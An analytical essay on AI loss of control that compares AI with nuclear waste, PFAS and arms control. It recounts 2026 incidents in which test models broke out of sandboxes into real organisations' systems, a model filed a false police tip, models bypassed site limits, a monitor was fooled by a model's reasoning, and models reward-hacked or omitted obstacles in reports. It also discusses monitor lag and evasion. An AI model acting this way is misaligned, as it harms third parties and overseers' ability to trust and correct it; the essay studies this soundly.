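The comparison with waste fails most clearly on planning. Waste such as PFAS or the contents of drum 68660 can't plan a way past a filter or an inspector. A safeguard against waste has to withstand heat, water and human carelessness, but one against an AI agent may also have to withstand the agent's attempts to get around it. Evidence from Hanford can't show how likely this is, so the comparison gives almost no support to the claim that AI may resist correction, but it doesn't count against the claim either.

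Warheads are harder to copy than AI models because each one needs scarce material and a specialised factory. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which are easy to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes and would take about 19 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had put them on a public file-sharing network, and Meta couldn't get all the copies back.

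A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers has much better control over the model than one that publishes them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer recall or correct every copy, just as nobody can take back long-lasting chemicals such as PFAS once they are in the sea.

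The resemblance is only partial. PFAS keep spreading through water and wildlife without further human action, while a copy of a model does nothing until someone runs it. The largest models need expensive computers, so governments may be able to limit their use even if they can't find every copy. An old model may also become less dangerous as people improve their defences. But computers become cheaper, and users can remove many of the developer's safeguards.

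AI is more like older systems in the way people come to depend on it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that it soon restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI could have refused, so this was hardly a loss of control. A system that ran a country's hospitals or power grid would be much harder to withdraw because, as Collingridge argued, a technology is hard to change once much else depends on it. This would be true even if the system had no goals.

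Arms control is a useful comparison for competition between countries over AI. Any government can slow down its own AI companies, but it can't make a rival do the same. Copies of a model are harder to count than missiles, but the most advanced chips come from only a few companies, as CFCs did, and large data centres are hard to hide. An agreement on AI might therefore work better if it covered chips and data centres instead of copies of models.

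| Feature | Comparison with older systems | Kind of failure it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour nobody predicted | Similar to CFCs, whose main danger safety tests missed | Effects no one foresaw |
| Published weights | Similar to PFAS, though copies need computers to do anything | Effects no one can remove |
| Weights kept by one company | Unlike waste, because the company can delete or change them | None, unless someone steals the weights |
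| Dependence on AI services | Similar to other mature systems | A system no one can stop without unacceptable losses |
| Rival companies and countries | Similar to arms races, though copying is easier | No one in charge of the whole |
| Planning and possible resistance | Waste and warheads do neither | A new way for a system to become impossible to stop |

AI also differs from waste and warheads in that it may help people control other things. It could check every packing procedure at a nuclear laboratory and find one that specified an "organic" absorbent where the specialists wanted a mineral one. It could compare satellite pictures, look for leaks in pipelines, or monitor other AI systems continuously. This would ease Wiener's problem, since one fast machine could check another and alert people.

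People would still have to make sure the monitor didn't share the faults of the system it monitored. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second may add as little protection as the repeated paperwork checks did at Los Alamos. A monitor from a different developer might do better, but it could still have learned the same errors from similar data. The safest arrangement would include some checks that don't rely on AI, such as having a chemist open the drum.

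## What incidents, reviews and hazard analyses show about control of AI

Several checks on AI models failed in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched the records of its own tests and found that Claude had also entered real organisations' systems and that nobody had noticed.

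### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July they told Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, and tried to contact the three victims. The two they reached hadn't detected anything.

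In each test a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. The models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions, because the testers wanted to know what they could do. According to the instructions, there was no internet access. Anthropic believed this too, but a configuration error in the test environment had left the internet open. Much like the operators at Moerdijk, the testers were wrong about how their own equipment was set up. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so there was plenty of time to end it if anyone had known that something was wrong.

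Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and fifteen real systems ran it before the library's security checks removed it less than an hour later. An unreleased research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operating failure than to a fault in the models, partly because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, after more tests, it retracted much of that assessment and said it now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited what it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made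 the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by luck. When researchers restarted it from the same point, it stopped again only about once in 18 tries.

Another set of tests counts against blaming everything on the configuration error, because the testers gave the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes these tests, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

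In August Anthropic found a fourth incident of its own, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried eight times to abandon its task, had no way to do so, and broke into other organisations' systems. The company's own search had missed the incident, and staff found it while gathering material for an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

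| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | About seven months |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | Up to nearly four months |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, on 28 September | 72 days |

In control-loop terms, people lost control of these test runs because they didn't know they needed to stop the models, although they could have. The evidence that models resist control is weaker. Anthropic found that its models stuck to their assigned tasks, didn't coordinate with other agents and didn't hide what they did.

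The OpenAI case is more worrying in this respect. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had communicated and cooperated before the attack on Hugging Face. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. According to the introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the main things missing were the ambition to take over fully and a view of humans as obstacles. Those are large omissions, but the agents broke out of a sealed environment on purpose, which a drum of waste cannot do.

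### A monitor that took the model's word

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which uses an AI model to read records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning described the targets as simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

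The auditors of drum 68660 had a similar problem, since they relied on a description of the waste from the people who had packed it. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution. The same monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model had written that it had caused harm. Running two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, would probably be safer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and then built a program that monitors tests in real time. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed and the task is possible. They must also tell the model what it should not do, rather than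 claim that it can't.

The new program reliably catches the behaviour in the recorded incidents, which is encouraging, though its builders already knew what to look for. In a simulation based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

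Part of the trouble came from Anthropic's earlier choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and the other was trained without them. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of behaviour, though within normal variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic could have released either version. It released the one without the exercises and now calls leaving them out a mistake.

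In another case, the company caught a problem early, in February 2026, when its staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. They discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and restarted from an earlier copy. They regained control with little loss, as people tend to when they are monitoring a system and can still go back.

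### A false tip and other actions on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. Claude models had submitted real forms, run commands on a server, obtained data that normally required a fee or a token, and got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company judged the effects minimal. In most cases, a model that couldn't finish a task worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

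In the best-documented case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip mentioned someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing sample text and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

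The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, nine days after finding it. They then found that their system had marked the tip as spam and that nobody had passed it to investigators. The police's safeguard therefore worked after Anthropic's had failed to stop the tip. The police called the delay unacceptable, which seems fair, since a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

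Anthropic stopped the test, cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, notified the agencies and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November the company was still holding back many tests that needed the internet and was monitoring web-search tests as they ran.

### Who decides what the public learns

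Almost all the evidence above comes from the company that made the models. It deserves credit for looking, and for publishing findings that embarrassed it. The victims it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions and the police hadn't noticed the tip, so without the company's searches the public might never have heard of them. Counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare companies, because a company that doesn't search its records has nothing to report and may look safer than one that does.

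A company also has some freedom in how it explains what it found. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later retreated from that explanation. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, also by thezvi, quotes his judgement that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". His judgement carries some weight because he knew what went into the reports, but it is general and doesn't show that any particular report was wrong.

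Outside reviewers are the obvious remedy, but they depend on the company for access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. METR responded with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

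Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

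This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but is little evidence of control. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that reassurance no longer holds once the model improves. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November. The model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both changes make a good test result less informative.

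METR had much more access for a second review, which looked at whether AI was speeding up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. The removals included some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they still can't check the reasoning for themselves.

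Reviewers can examine several companies at once. In a pilot in February and March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the companies took part voluntarily. Inspectors for the chemical weapons treaty had a right to watch the destruction plants at work, and AI reviewers would learn more if they had a similar right.

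### From a late command to a lost codebase

Incidents show only what has already gone wrong. Hazard analysis tries to find other problems before they happen, and several researchers have used Leveson's method, STPA, to do this.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives people who run systems containing AI a list of prompts about how each part of a control loop might lead to a loss of control. The paper deals with a simple loop and leaves for later systems with many AI agents, systems that improve themselves, and systems with no single controller. Theories of gradual loss of control are mostly about this last kind.

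In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues apply STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They use public documents to reconstruct a typical company. In this company, an oversight team supervises the engineers and the agent, the engineers give the agent work, and the agent changes the company's code.

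In one scenario, an oversight team can shut down a running copy of the agent. The hazard is that the safeguards no longer match what the agent can do, for example because the company has switched to a more capable model but kept monitors that suited the old one. The agent makes a harmful change, and the team gives the right command too late, either because the warning waited in a queue or because the team saw it at once but needed approval to act. By then the damage is in the code, and the loss is that people can no longer reliably direct or reverse what happens there.

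An AI agent can do damage before it is stopped even if the monitor detects the problem, the team makes the right decision and the shutdown command works. Carlucci and colleagues note that monitoring may lag about 30 minutes behind the agent. If an agent makes one change a minute, it will have made 30 by the time the warning arrives, and a hundred such agents will have made 3,000. The company could shorten the delay, or it could hold each change back until the monitor has checked it, which would slow the agents but keep the delay from causing harm.

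They also describe how good safeguards might decay in ordinary use. Engineers collect exceptions to the rules, managers switch off alarms that never find anything, and reviewers have more code to check. All of these changes come from the same pressure to work faster, so safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together. As the agent writes more of the code and the tests, its own habits become the standard for judging its later work.

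The evidence for these patterns is mostly indirect. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to company records and didn't estimate how likely the hazards were. They acknowledge that language models helped generate their list and that other analysts might produce a different one. Their method for studying gradual decay also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, which may not hold for an AI agent.

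One of their warnings did fit what Anthropic found. They expected that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its code will tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code. They meant human reviewers, but the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account made much the same mistake. The January incident went unnoticed for seven months, which also suggests that late feedback is a real problem. But one match and one delay can't show that the method predicts accidents better than common sense would.

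### Who can slow down, and by how much

Carlucci and colleagues found that the companies' published rules authorized someone to expand a model's use before an audit, but named no one authorized to restrict it. Someone may have that authority without being named in the documents. Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 showed that companies can hold back when their leaders want to.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of its behaviour. The reported problems were more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI kept control of that product by stopping its release. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra with known weaknesses. According to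 thezvi, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of behaviour but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's behaviour. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. He also said the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

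Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development, then estimated how much time this would gain. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), their model gave a median delay of 2 to 3 days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of postponed training. A small gain is plausible because the company's other research continues, as does its competitors' research. The exact figure depends on the forecasters' assumptions about how AI progress works, and it can't be checked against what would have happened that autumn without the delay.

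Anthropic could delay its own training, but by this estimate it had almost no control over the pace of the field. The delay may still have been worthwhile if the company used the six weeks to fix its security, since those fixes would help even if no one else slowed down.

### A week of outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. So many failures in one week naturally led people to suspect a common cause, and some suspected AI.

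The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, found little to suggest that AI had caused the outages. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its downtime. The article reported one indirect link. AI tools have been finding security flaws faster, so organisations are hurrying to repair them, and hasty repairs can cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such a repair.

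If that is right, a safety measure caused the outage, just as a zirconium plate added for safety caused the trouble in the Fermi reactor. The outage isn't a case of people losing control of an AI system. The outages show how much depends on a few networks, which would matter if an AI system ran or attacked one of them. A fault in one widely used model could also affect many organisations at once, though that didn't happen in November.

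### Asking the researchers

Incidents and outages can't show how likely people are to lose control of much more powerful systems, so some researchers have asked experts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some respondents for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%.

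They asked other respondents the same question about "future AI advances", without mentioning control, and the median was 5%. This is odd, because losing control is only one way AI might cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The researchers had assigned the questions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Mentioning a particular way for things to go wrong may make the outcome easier to imagine. Both numbers show that many specialists took the danger seriously, but they aren't precise enough to use in a calculation.

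Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing to answer than others. The respondents also answered in late 2023, nearly three years before the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Christiano, who has seen the recent evidence, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better. His estimate is one person's judgement, and it depends on how companies build AI, which they and governments can still change.
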